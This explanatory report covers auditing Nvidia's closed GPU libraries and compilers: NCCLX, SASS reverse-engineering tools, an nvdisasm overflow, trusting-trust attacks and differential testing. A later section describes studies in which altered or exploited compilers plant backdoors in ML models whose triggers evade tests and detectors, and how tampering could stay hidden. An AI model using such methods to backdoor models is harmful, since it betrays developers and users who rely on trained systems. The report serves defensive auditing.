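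Removing the copies caused data to pile up in the network's switches. NCCL's small chunks had limited how much data was in the network at any moment, but CTran now sent whole messages. Meta's engineers made CTran split messages again and cap the amount of data in transit. The cap is higher for distant GPUs because more data must be in transit to keep those links busy.

Si and colleagues report these gains over standard NCCL:

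| Measure | Gain | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time per Llama 4 training step | Up to 12% shorter | Various |
| Start-up of a training run | Up to 11 times faster | 96K GPUs |
| GPU memory used for communication | Almost halved | Large Llama 4 runs, with detailed figures for 64K GPUs |
| Medium-sized transfers between two GPUs | 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast | Two GPUs |

In the best case, a 12% shorter step would let 100,000 GPUs do the work of nearly 114,000, which helps to explain why Meta thought the effort worthwhile. Start-up time matters because frequent hardware failures at this scale force jobs to restart often. Standard NCCL took more than four minutes to start on 96K GPUs, partly because the processes had to contact the first process one at a time.

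Meta also wrote an all-reduce that keeps working when a machine fails. The GPUs are split into groups of about 4,000, and each group trains a full copy of the model. If a machine fails, its group drops out and the others continue without its gradients. The group can rejoin after it is repaired.

These figures come from NCCLX's developers, and the "up to" numbers are best cases on Meta's network. Only part of the advantage comes from a faster transport. NCCL also has a mode that avoids the copies, and it performed about as well as CTran in the test between two GPUs. Meta couldn't use that mode in production because it worked poorly with PyTorch's GPU memory management. Much of the gain in production came from Meta's ability to fit the library to the rest of its software.

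Meta designed NCCLX for more than 100,000 GPUs and reports production runs on up to about 100,000. According to PyTorch's *torchcomms*, Meta has used NCCLX to train both Llama 3 and Llama 4 and runs all its generative AI services on it. This is good evidence that a company can modify NCCL heavily and depend on the result.

### torchcomms and RCCL

Meta released the source code of NCCLX and CTran together with torchcomms, an experimental communication interface for PyTorch. A program that uses torchcomms can run on NCCLX, standard NCCL, AMD's RCCL or Gloo, a library used mainly for communication between CPUs. Others can write new backends, which run inside the training process, and distribute them as ordinary Python packages. PyTorch plans to move all its distributed training to torchcomms once the interface is stable, which would make it easier to switch communication libraries.

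RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL for AMD GPUs, keeps many of NCCL's function names and takes in new features from Nvidia's releases, so AMD benefits from Nvidia's work but also has to follow Nvidia's decisions. AMD's *Use the RCCL device API and GIN* gives a small example. RCCL had numbered two of its network backends 5 and 6. NCCL 2.31 then assigned 5 to a new backend for Amazon's network, and AMD had to renumber its own two to 6 and 7. A user who upgrades RCCL and keeps the old setting would request the wrong backend.

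### What a fork costs

A fork is a separately maintained copy of a program, and its maintainers have to keep up with the original. Nvidia releases new versions of NCCL often. The newest version listed in Nvidia's *NCCL Release Notes* (2026) was 2.29.2 in the January edition and 2.30.3 in the April edition, and the download page now offers 2.32.6. For each version, the fork's maintainers must work out which changes conflict with their own. If they wait, they miss new hardware support and bug fixes, such as the fix in version 2.31.2 for a fault that could corrupt data in certain shared memory regions.

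Plugins reduce this work but don't remove it. The tuner interface went from version 2 to version 5 in two years, as Zheng notes, so plugin authors also have to keep updating their code.

Meta limited the merging by keeping CTran separate from the original NCCL code. NCCL used to reserve memory for every algorithm at the start. Meta changed its copy to wait until the program first used an algorithm, and shared the idea with Nvidia, which has had a similar feature in NCCL since version 2.22. Others contribute code directly, as Amazon's engineers did with the network backend that took AMD's number. Once Nvidia accepts a change, the contributor no longer has to reapply it to each new version.

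Testing is harder to share because some faults appear only on very large clusters, and few companies can set aside 100,000 GPUs to look for them. Meta built an emulator that runs NCCL's code on ordinary CPUs, with stand-ins for the CUDA and network libraries. With 32 processes on each of 3,072 servers, it could simulate NCCL starting up on 98,304 GPUs. Meta found that connections silently failed beyond about 64,000 processes because a queue in the operating system overflowed. But checking that a GPU kernel adds gradients correctly still requires real GPUs, because the emulator doesn't run CUDA itself. The paper on NCCLX has 38 authors, which gives some idea of how many people such a project can involve.

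Even a company with these resources depends on the rest of Nvidia's software. Before a network card can read a program's GPU memory directly, the driver has to register that memory. Registration usually took Meta at most a few milliseconds but occasionally took 100. Si and colleagues traced the delays mainly to processes waiting for one another inside the GPU's RDMA driver, and were working with Nvidia to find the root cause and fix it. They also avoided one way of overlapping communication with matrix multiplication because it would have meant replacing cuBLAS's GPU kernels with custom ones that are often slower. NCCLX's kernels, like NCCL's, go through Nvidia's closed assembler, ptxas.

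In version 2.31.2, Nvidia added a vendor-defined field to the settings that a program can pass with each collective, which Nvidia said was for custom forks. A fork can keep its own options in this field, such as a choice of transport, so it doesn't have to change the layout of Nvidia's settings and repair it after every merge. The field doesn't make it easier to maintain changes deeper in the library, where a fork like NCCLX differs most from the original.

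## What can outsiders learn by taking the closed binaries apart?

Outsiders can unpack Nvidia's closed libraries, list the GPU instructions inside and change some of them, but the published tools don't yet let them work out what a whole library does. Nvidia's standard licence forbids disassembling these files, although researchers have published studies of the machine code in cuBLAS and cuDNN.

### What a library file contains

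In a closed library such as cuBLAS, the CPU code checks the caller's request, picks a GPU kernel and launches it. The GPU kernels sit in a fatbin inside the same file. *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) notes that software makers may leave PTX out of the fatbin to save space or protect their methods. As a result, SASS is sometimes the only GPU code outsiders can get.

Nvidia's cuBLAS 13.4.1 package for ordinary Linux servers is 405 MB, and its cuDNN package is larger. Wan and colleagues extracted the code for a single GPU generation, Turing, from 18 Nvidia libraries, including these two, and counted 90 million instructions. Reading one instruction per second, day and night, would take almost three years.

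The CPU part is easier to study because analysts have had good tools for CPU programs for many years. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable set of tools for GPU code. Any code that opens files or contacts other machines is also more likely to be in the CPU part.

### Listing the instructions

Nvidia supplies two programs for looking inside its binaries. The first is usually cuobjdump, which extracts the cubins and any PTX from a library. Then nvdisasm lists the SASS in a cubin and can graph the paths that a GPU kernel might take. Nvidia's *CUDA Binary Utilities* shows the SASS for a GPU kernel that adds two lists of numbers. It has the same load, add and store steps as the PTX version, under the names LDG, FADD and STG.

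Nvidia's documentation gives each instruction a name and a short description, but not its exact format or side effects. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, found that Nvidia's disassembler, nvdisasm, sometimes prints the same text for different machine instructions. In one Nvidia library for the new Rubin GPUs, nvdisasm omitted a modifier even though the instruction had a bit set for it, so an auditor who read only the text would have missed the modifier.

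### A flaw in the disassembler

Opening a suspicious file in nvdisasm can be dangerous. *NVIDIA nvdisasm REL section header parsing heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2025), from Cisco's security group Talos, describes a flaw that Talos researcher Dimitrios Tatsis found in version 12.8.90. A specially made file could cause nvdisasm to write past the end of a block of memory, which might let an attacker run code on the analyst's machine.

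The fault occurred when nvdisasm read a table from the file. It reserved memory based on the table's stated size but used a different formula to decide how much to write. For a stated size of 25 bytes, it reserved 48 bytes and wrote 64. The attacker controlled both the stated size and the data.

Talos reported the flaw to Nvidia in May 2025, and Nvidia released a fix that September. Talos rated the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. The public catalogue of software flaws, CVE (2025), lists another memory flaw in nvdisasm, which affects every version before CUDA 13.0. Nvidia scored that one at only 3.3, even though it says an attacker might be able to run code with the user's privileges. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of this second flaw when it assessed it.

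Both flaws were accidental, but they matter for audits because a compromised library could contain a cubin designed to attack whoever inspects it. An analyst can reduce this risk by running a current version of nvdisasm on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable.

### Working out what instructions do

Researchers fill the gaps in Nvidia's documentation by experiment. To test an instruction, Wan and colleagues used Nvidia's debugger to pause a program just before it. They then put chosen values into the registers (the small storage slots that instructions work on), ran that one instruction and checked which registers had changed. They also drew on earlier reverse engineering and on Nvidia's PTX manual, since many SASS instructions resemble PTX ones.

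In this way they worked out the format and function of 47 Turing instructions. These 47 are used so often that they account for 88% of the instructions in the 18 libraries. Their tool can't handle the rest, about 10 million instructions.

Other researchers measure the hardware's speed. Nvidia published no detailed white paper on its data-centre Blackwell GPUs, so Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, spent months testing the chips, including the instructions for tensor cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units. Such measurements show how the hardware behaves and help programmers write faster GPU kernels, but they don't show how cuBLAS uses the hardware.

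Outsiders can also learn about instruction formats from nvdisasm itself, which needs descriptions of those formats to print instructions. A project called DocumentSASS captures the descriptions that nvdisasm unpacks as it runs. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) used them as a starting point for a machine-readable specification, but finding the exact position and role of each field from the raw text took a lot of cross-referencing.

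### Writing SASS without Nvidia's assembler

Nvidia provides a disassembler for SASS but no public assembler to turn its output back into machine code, so outsiders have written their own. *CuAsmRL* (2025) names MaxAs, for early GPU generations, as the first, followed by TuringAs and CuAssembler for newer ones. The developers of these tools had to work out the encoding rules largely by hand, and a wrong rule can silently produce the wrong instruction.

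Gai's assembler, F2Asm, learns the rules from examples. Each SASS instruction on recent GPUs is 128 bits long, and F2Asm relies on the fact that changing one bit of a register number flips a fixed set of bits in the instruction. Suppose that it has seen the same instruction with registers R0, R1 and R2, and that y(R) is the machine code for register R. It can then work out the code for R3:

y(R3) = y(R0) ⊕ y(R1) ⊕ y(R2)

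The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the inputs have a 1 in that position. This works because 3 (11 in binary) combines the single bits of 1 (01) and 2 (10). F2Asm applies the same algebra to every operand at once. If it can't derive an instruction from its examples, it reports an error instead of guessing.

To test F2Asm, Gai disassembled 3,225 cubins for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and reassembled them. All 3.4 billion bytes of executable code matched the originals. This shows that F2Asm can reproduce the encoding, but not that anyone understands what the code is for.

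The method also partly checks nvdisasm. If the disassembler prints identical text for two different instructions, F2Asm finds a contradiction in its examples. It found 5,830 contradictions among 25 million Blackwell instructions, and Gai removed them all by correcting for three ambiguities in how nvdisasm prints values. F2Asm couldn't detect an instruction that nvdisasm consistently misnamed.

### How DeepSeek edited compiled code

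DeepGEMM, a library of matrix-multiplication GPU kernels from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows that partial knowledge can be useful. Its developers noticed that a CUTLASS kernel ran faster when compiled with nvcc 12.3 than with 12.2. They compared the SASS from the two compiler versions and found that a single bit differed in a regular pattern across a series of addition instructions.

They learned from the code of independent assemblers that this bit controls yielding, which they guessed lets the GPU switch to another group of threads while one group waits. They then wrote a script that changed both this bit and a bit that controls register reuse in the multiply-and-add instructions of their own compiled GPU kernels. Some matrix multiplications became more than 10% faster.

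An older version of *DeepGEMM* includes settings to switch this step off or print its details. The developers dropped the step in July 2025 because nvcc 12.9 had begun to arrange the instructions that way itself, according to the project's news page. They had improved on Nvidia's compiler without having its source code or being sure what the bit did, but they were editing GPU kernels they had written themselves. Finding an unwanted function in cuBLAS would mean understanding code whose purpose they didn't already know.

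### Recovering readable programs

A lifter translates machine code back into a form that analysis tools can use. NVLift and CuLifter both translate SASS into LLVM's intermediate code, which many existing tools support.

One obstacle is that SASS doesn't label the type of its data. The same register can hold a fraction and then a whole number, and compilers sometimes exploit this. To calculate 1/√x, for example, a GPU kernel may treat the bits of a fraction as a whole number for one step. A lifter that misses the switch produces a program that runs but gives wrong answers. CuLifter infers the type of each value from the instructions around it. When Zhao and colleagues turned this feature off, 87% of the GPU kernels ran incorrectly.

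SASS also doesn't name every register an instruction uses. One Hopper matrix-multiplication instruction names four operands but uses 164 registers, so a lifter has to account for the registers that aren't listed.

NVLift translated 11 test GPU kernels, but only five gave the right results. The other six crashed because the lifter had misread some memory addresses. CuLifter translated all 11,977 GPU kernels in a collection that included code from Nvidia's own libraries, and more than 90% of those that Zhao and colleagues could test ran correctly. That accuracy is good enough for many kinds of analysis, but an auditor looking for one hidden function can't assume that the lifter translated it correctly.

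### Watching the code run

NVBit, a research tool from Nvidia, examines GPU code while a program runs. It reads the SASS of each function when the GPU first loads it, and can insert code before or after any instruction. An analyst could use it to count instructions or record every memory address that a cuBLAS GPU kernel reads, without any source code.

Because NVBit works at load time, it can also reach code that isn't in the library file, such as the GPU kernels that cuDNN generates while running. Load-time access may matter even for precompiled code on Blackwell. Gai found that each section of executable code in the Blackwell cubins was paired with a second, undocumented section. An independent analysis, *ELF/Cubin Output*, describes this second section as material that Nvidia's software can use to finish or adapt the code when it links or loads the program. If that is right, the SASS in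 the file may differ from what the GPU runs.

NVBit shows only what happens on the inputs that the analyst tries. It would miss a function triggered only by a date or matrix size that the analyst didn't test, although the function's instructions might still be visible in the loaded code. NVBit also slows programs down, and Nvidia's *NVBit* page offers no guarantee of support. The April 2026 version, listed in Nvidia's *Releases*, has only early, limited support for the instructions that Hopper and Blackwell use to move large blocks of data.

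The available tools cover different GPU generations. The main generations here, from oldest to newest, are Volta, Turing, Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU’s SASS code* describes JEB, a commercial tool listed last in the table.

| Tool | What it provides | GPU generations |
|---|---|---|
| cuobjdump and nvdisasm | Extracted GPU code and a list of its instructions | Turing to Blackwell; Rubin with the CUDA 13.4 preview |
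| NVBit | A record of what GPU code does as it runs | Several, including Hopper and Blackwell |
| TuringAs | Machine code from SASS text | Volta, Turing and Ampere |
| F2Asm | Machine code from SASS text | Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin |
| NVLift | LLVM code for 47 common instructions | Turing |
| CuLifter | LLVM code for whole GPU kernels | Turing, Hopper and Blackwell |
| JEB | A list of instructions and an experimental decompiler | Volta to Blackwell |

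### What AI models have added

Language models can do some of this work. The most ambitious example is *nvopen-tools*, a study of ptxas by a developer who uses the name GrigoryEvko. The project's page says that a language model wrote all of its content. The project includes a long reference on how ptxas works and tools for unpacking the fatbins in libraries such as cuBLAS.

That reference, *PTXAS v13.0*, describes a 38 MB program with about 40,000 functions, which takes GPU code through 159 optimisation phases. A decompiler produced C-like code for 99% of the functions. But *Methodology*, the project's account of its analysis, says the project identified only about 200 key functions individually and was certain about roughly 30 of them. Many of the functions it didn't identify individually are nearly identical routines for encoding instructions.

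The analysis also reports that ptxas deliberately puts errors into compiled GPU code if it finds a file with a particular name in the folder where it is running. *Methodology* interprets this as a way for Nvidia to test its own compiler checks, which is plausible and innocent. If the report is correct, it shows that reverse engineering can uncover unexpected behaviour in a closed compiler. Anyone with that version of ptxas could test the claim, and the project's findings need to be checked in this way, though Gai's study supports one of them by confirming that the extra sections in Blackwell cubins exist.

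This work covers ptxas, a CPU program, rather than the GPU code in Nvidia's libraries. There is less evidence that AI can analyse SASS. Zhao and colleagues cite CASS, which uses language models to translate SASS into assembly code for AMD GPUs with 37.5% accuracy. Gai designed F2Asm so that an AI coding agent could extend it to new GPUs, but the published tests measure the assembler, not an agent's ability to find hidden behaviour.

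### Can anyone trust the compiler?

A compromised compiler can turn clean source code into a malicious program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes a C compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Someone reading the compiler's source could have spotted the code that did this, so Thompson added more code that made the compiler insert both additions whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source. Thompson could then delete both from the source, and compilers built from it would still add the backdoor.

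An altered ptxas could in principle tamper with NCCL in a similar way. It could recognise the GPU kernel that adds gradients and produce SASS that adds them slightly wrongly, while NCCL's source and PTX both looked correct. There is no evidence that this has happened, but errors of this general kind do occur by accident, such as the compiler fault that Nvidia fixed in CUDA 13.2 Update 2. An attacker who altered ptxas wouldn't need Thompson's second trick, because outsiders can't read ptxas's source.

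The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling. It requires the suspect compiler, A, its source code and a second compiler, T, from an unrelated maker:

1. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, will contain different machine code from A, but should behave in the same way.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B, to produce C.
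3. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

If A came from that source and the build process is repeatable, C and A should be identical. A backdoor in A that isn't in the source would make them differ, unless T had the same backdoor. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. A match means that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source, though it doesn't prove that the source is harmless.

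Outsiders can't run this test on ptxas because they don't have its source. The test would also need adapting, since ptxas is a CPU program and doesn't compile itself. *Methodology* identifies GCC as the compiler that built ptxas. With the source and build instructions, outsiders could rebuild ptxas with a copy of GCC they had already checked, and compare the result with Nvidia's file.

Outsiders also lack an independent replacement that turns PTX into SASS. F2Asm starts from SASS text, so it can't check the choices that ptxas made earlier. Debian's *nvptx-none-as* describes a tool that produces no SASS and uses ptxas to check its output, although it sounds like a PTX assembler. Even with a full replacement, outsiders would have to compare what the two compiled programs compute rather than their bytes, because independently written compilers would choose different registers and order instructions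 differently.

Researchers could also use lifters to check ptxas. They could compile a GPU kernel from known source, lift the resulting SASS and test whether the lifted program behaves as the source specifies. The lifted version shouldn't go back through ptxas, because ptxas might alter both sides of the comparison in the same way. NVLift's tests have this weakness, because they compile both the lifted code and the reference code into SASS. CuLifter's tests run the lifted code on a CPU instead. Zhao and colleagues designed those tests to find mistakes in their lifter, but a similar set-up could reveal an altered GPU kernel if the test inputs triggered the change.

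## Can testing show that a closed library computes the right result?

Developers can test a closed library without reading its code, and such tests catch many faults. But testing can't show that every result will be right, because a library like cuBLAS accepts far more inputs than anyone could try.

### Comparing two implementations

The usual method is differential testing, in which the tester runs the same input through the closed library and a slower, trusted implementation, then compares the outputs. For a matrix multiplication, the trusted version can be a few lines of CPU code using 64-bit arithmetic. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, so a script can keep generating new inputs.

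cuDNN's attention is convenient to test against a reference because PyTorch has a plain mathematical version of the same operation. But on a GPU, the plain version still uses cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, so a tester who suspects both libraries should run the plain version on a CPU.

A thread on PyTorch's forum, *RTX5080 is different from CPU calculation result in backward with long seq*, gives an example. A user ran attention forwards and backwards on a CPU and on an RTX 5080 graphics card, and printed the largest gradient for Q, K and V each time. These are the figures for Q:

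| Sequence length | Size of the values in K | Largest gradient on the CPU | Largest gradient on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | Normal | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 20 times normal | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| 151 | 20 times normal | 0.0011 | 2,272 |

The GPU's gradient was about two million times larger than the CPU's, but only when the sequence was longer and the values in K were large. The script drew new random numbers for each device, so the user could compare only the general size of the gradients, which was enough to show a gap this wide. The user didn't identify which library was at fault.

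### Why correct results differ

A tester can rarely insist on identical outputs, because computers round. Two programs without bugs can get different results by adding and subtracting the same numbers in a different order. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. In this format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

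Training often uses shorter number formats, which round more coarsely. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has 8 significant binary digits, so it can't represent 257 exactly. The 8-bit format E4M3 has 4, so it can't represent 17 exactly.

GPUs also add numbers in an order that suits the hardware. One thread might add a list from beginning to end, while 32 threads might each add part of it and then combine their totals in pairs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reconstructs these orders without looking inside the kernels. In a matrix multiplication, the order depends on how many products each tensor-core instruction takes in, but not on the block sizes that programmers adjust for speed.

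Nvidia documents little about how tensor cores round their results. Its programming guide, quoted in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024), specifies only "at least a single precision" (32-bit) for adding up values when the result is 32-bit. Researchers have had to find out the rest by experiment, and have sometimes corrected one another. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), for example, contradicts an earlier study's conclusion that tensor cores round towards zero. It reports that older tensor cores add 2 and −2⁻⁴⁰ to get exactly 2. Rounding towards zero would not give 2, because 2 is slightly more than the true sum.

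Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, measured the rounding on 11 Nvidia GPUs. In one test on a V100, they added 2.25 and two products, each equal to 2⁻²³. The GPU returned the exact answer, 2.25 + 2⁻²², when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but lost both small products and returned 2.25 when it came from 1 × 2.25.

The researchers also found that GPU generations add products differently. With 16-bit inputs, an A100 adds eight products at a time before it rounds, while an H100 adds 16. With 8-bit inputs, the H100's native instruction keeps 13 binary places during the addition, and the B200's keeps 25. A correct program can therefore give different results when it is moved to newer GPUs.

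These differences are usually tiny. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three image classifiers before and after compilation with each of three deep-learning compilers, using 100 inputs for each comparison. The outputs always differed somewhere, but by less than a millionth, and the predicted label never changed.

### How much difference to allow

Testers deal with rounding by setting a tolerance. A common rule accepts an output y if

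|y − r| ≤ a + b|r|

where r is the trusted result, a is an absolute tolerance and b is a relative one. If a is 0.001, b is 0.01 and the trusted result is 5, the test accepts anything from 4.949 to 5.051.

PyTorch's attention tests, in the file *test transformers*, set the tolerance partly by measurement. The code calculates the error between a "true value" and a computed one, takes the larger of that error and a default for the data type, and multiplies it by a "fudge factor".

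Correct libraries fail the test if the tolerance is too tight, but a tolerance that is too loose lets faulty ones pass. For example, a library that made every result 0.1% too large would pass a test that allowed 1% error. Testers can look for such a bias by averaging the errors. If rounding errors have a typical size of σ, are independent and fall equally on both sides of zero, the average of n of them is typically about σ/√n. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, so the average error should be about σ/4,096. A constant bias of σ/100 would be about 40 times that size and easy to see.

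Tensor cores make this test harder to interpret. They often cut off the last binary digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, which can bias even correct results. Testers therefore need to know how the chip normally rounds.

A stricter approach is to imitate the hardware's rounding in software and require the library's output to match bit for bit. Khattak and Mikaitis built models for this purpose, and *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the arithmetic of Ampere tensor cores. A tester who had such a model and knew the order in which a GPU kernel adds numbers could in principle predict the kernel's exact output and notice a change of a single bit.

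But these models also come from testing, so they can miss rare cases. Khattak and Mikaitis compared theirs with real GPUs on large sets of random inputs, yet they learned of one mismatch only when a user reported it on GitHub. It occurred when every product was smaller than about 10⁻³⁸, where the A100 aligns numbers differently before adding them.

### How many tests are enough?

Testing one case provides little evidence about others, because a library may use different GPU kernels for them. A tester might find that cuBLAS multiplies 4,096 × 4,096 matrices correctly on an H100, but the library could run untested code for a different matrix shape, data type or chip.

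NVIDIA's *Attention* breaks down cuDNN's support for attention by GPU generation, data type, memory layout, mask type and vector width, among other things. Four GPU generations, three data types, three layouts, three masks and four widths would make 432 combinations to test. The tester would also have to vary the sequence length and repeat everything for the backward pass.

An upgrade can also change which code runs. In cuDNN 9.21.0, Nvidia added a component for fused matrix multiplications on Blackwell GPUs. cuDNN now sends some calls to this component when heuristics predict that it will be fastest. Programs can use it without any changes, so a developer might not realise that their earlier tests no longer cover the code they run.

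Rare faults are hard to find by random testing. If a fraction p of calls gives a wrong result, the chance that n random tests include at least one wrong result is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one call in a million is wrong, 100,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of finding an error. Raising that chance to 95% requires about three million tests. Training makes far more calls than that. If 1,000 GPUs each make 1,000 calls per step, they make ten billion calls in 10,000 steps, and about 10,000 of those would be wrong.

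This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the calls in training. If they don't, the choice of inputs can matter more than their number. For example, if a fault affects every sequence length except multiples of 128, testing random lengths would reveal it almost immediately, but testing only 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 would never reveal it.

Nobody can test every input. Khattak and Mikaitis calculate that even a single sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs.

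Developers can avoid part of this problem by checking real calls during training. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check a matrix multiplication. To test whether C = AB, a developer can choose a random vector r and compare Cr with A(Br). For n × n matrices, the full multiplication takes about 2n³ operations and the check about 6n², so when n is 4,096, the check needs less than a thousandth of the arithmetic.

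In exact arithmetic, if r consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong C passes at most half the time. Ten checks with different vectors reduce the chance of missing the error to less than one in a thousand. Floating-point arithmetic again requires a tolerance, so small errors can still pass. The developer also has to run the check with code from outside the suspect library.

### Faults that gave wrong results

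Nvidia's release notes record many accidental faults that gave wrong results. The first cuDNN fault in this table comes from the notes for versions 9.7.0 and 9.7.1, and the others from the notes for later versions. Nvidia doesn't say who found the faults.

| Wrong result | Trigger | Workaround listed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradients of convolutions | Any of four cuDNN engines (methods of doing the calculation) | Filter out those engines | 9.7.1, the next release |
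| Attention gradients | A fixed sequence length that isn't a multiple of 128 | None | 9.15.1 |
| Gradients of normalisation layers, which rescale values | Reuse of the wrong GPU kernel from a cache | Switch off the default cache | 9.23.0, the next release |
| Depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately | Inputs of different sizes, one after another | None | 9.24.0 |

The attention fault sometimes produced NaN ("not a number"), a special value that developers can easily detect, but it could also produce ordinary numbers that were wrong.

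Two of these faults depended on earlier calls. cuDNN 9.22 introduced a default cache of GPU kernels and sometimes took the wrong kernel from it. The depthwise convolution fault could occur when a program processed a 112 × 112 input and a 14 × 14 input in either order, so a tester who started a new process for each size would have missed it.

Some fixes take much longer than one release. Nvidia has listed the fault in fused matrix multiplications with different batch sizes since cuDNN 9.24.0, and it remains open eight releases later, in 9.28.1. Nvidia also took many releases to fix the cuBLAS fault that dated from CUDA 12.6.

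NCCL has had shape-dependent faults too. In version 2.29.7, Nvidia fixed a fault in the function oneRankReduce that arose when the number of elements wasn't a multiple of the number of blocks. Judging by its name, the function handles groups with only one GPU. Nvidia links the fix to issue 1950 on GitHub but doesn't describe the symptom, so the function may have given wrong values or failed. A test on several GPUs probably wouldn't have run the function, and a test on one GPU could have missed the fault if the elements divided evenly among the blocks.

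Framework developers can also respond to problems by switching to another library. In October 2024, PyTorch 2.5 made cuDNN attention the default on H100 and newer GPUs (PyTorch, 2024). Version 2.5.1 made it optional again. The release note, copied in NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.5.1*, gives the reason only as "Several issues related to CuDNN Attention". Those issues could have been crashes or errors in how PyTorch called cuDNN, so the note doesn't establish that cuDNN calculated attention wrongly.

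A fault that Nvidia fixed in cuDNN 9.5.1 might have contributed to the change in PyTorch 2.5.1, but neither Nvidia's release notes nor PyTorch's connect the two. The backward pass for attention had assumed that two of its inputs had the same memory layout, which could make it read the wrong values. PyTorch made cuDNN the first choice on H100 and B200 GPUs in version 2.9, a year after the original release, according to drisspg (2025), a PyTorch developer.

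### Deliberate changes

Accidental faults like these often occur in code that programmers tend to get wrong, such as code for caching, new hardware or sizes that don't divide evenly. Testers can concentrate on these areas, and other users may report the faults that testers miss.

Someone who tampered with a library could make the change take effect only under conditions a tester was unlikely to try. They could also run PyTorch's public tests beforehand to make sure the altered library passed. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to cuBLAS, cuDNN or NCCL, but researchers have shown that compilers can change models in ways that ordinary tests miss.

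*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an altered compiler could give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger in the input. The backdoor wasn't in the training data or the original model, so a developer who examined only those wouldn't have found it.

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead leave the compiler unmodified and prepare a model whose backdoor takes effect only after compilation. In tests with six models, three compilers (none of them Nvidia's) and two hardware platforms, the trigger did nothing before compilation and worked every time afterwards. On ordinary inputs, the compiled models made the same predictions as the originals. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the uncompiled models.

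Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In 31 of them, they found "natural triggers", inputs for which compilation alone changed the prediction. Nobody had planted these triggers. The finding is less alarming because the search began with inputs on which the model was almost undecided between two answers, so a small rounding difference was enough to change the result.

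Both studies changed finished models. Making a model learn a chosen behaviour by altering the arithmetic during training would probably be harder, and neither study tested this. But their results mean that a model can behave normally in every ordinary test after compilation and still respond to a hidden trigger.

### Would developers notice during training?

Some developers might reply that they don't need to test libraries this thoroughly, because they would notice if a serious fault damaged the model. They can track the loss during training, evaluate the model's abilities, and rerun part of the training.

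The loss curve can reveal large errors. A gradient two million times too large would often make the loss jump, but many developers automatically shrink unusually large gradients, which could hide the error. Small errors are harder to see because the loss is an average over many examples. If a change raised the loss by 5 on one example in a million, the average would rise by only 0.000005, far less than it normally varies between steps.

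Evaluations can reveal a general loss of ability, but only if the developer knows how well the model should have done. They are unlikely to reveal a hidden response unless a question happens to trigger it.

Rerunning a training job with the same library will often repeat the same mistake, so this check works best for intermittent faults, such as those that depend on timing. If the rerun uses a different library, tiny rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps until the two runs have noticeably different weights, even if both libraries are correct.

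Replaying individual steps is more useful. The developer saves the weights and the batch of examples, recalculates the gradient with another implementation and checks that the two results agree within a tolerance. Each comparison starts from the same weights, so rounding differences can't build up over thousands of steps.

| Change | Loss curve | Evaluations | Rerun with the same library | Individual steps with another implementation |
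|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors in many calls | Likely to reveal it | Likely to reveal it | Misses it if the errors repeat | Likely to reveal it |
| Small, constant bias | Likely to miss it | Reveal it only if ability suffers | Misses it | Can reveal it if the developer averages the errors |
| Intermittent errors | Reveals only large ones | Likely to miss it | May reveal it | May reveal it |
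| Errors on rare shapes or values | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Misses it | Reveals it only if a replayed step includes them |
| Hidden response to a trigger | Likely to miss it | Reveal it only if a question includes the trigger | Misses it | Reveals it only if a replayed step includes the trigger |

The developers' reply is reasonable for most accidental faults. Such a fault probably does little harm if it changes neither the loss nor the evaluations, because nobody designed it to cause harm. But someone who altered a library deliberately might want to change the model's behaviour in only a few situations, and could do so without affecting its average performance.

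## Who finds and fixes security flaws, and what can users patch themselves?

Outside researchers find many of the security flaws in Nvidia's software, but Nvidia writes almost all of the fixes. Users can repair NCCL and the open kernel modules themselves, but they have to wait for Nvidia to fix cuDNN, the user-space driver and the GSP firmware.

### From report to bulletin

Researchers report flaws privately to Nvidia's Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT). The team confirms each flaw, arranges a fix or workaround and publishes a security bulletin, after which the researcher may discuss it in public. Flaws in Nvidia's open kernel modules go through the same process. The modules' source code comes with a file, *Report a Security Vulnerability*, that gives PSIRT's web form and email address.

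A flaw gets a CVE number, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-24187, if customers have to download something to fix it. If Nvidia can repair the flaw on its own cloud servers, its policy is normally only to mention the finder on a web page. Nvidia scores each flaw from 0 to 10 using CVSS, a common system in which 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

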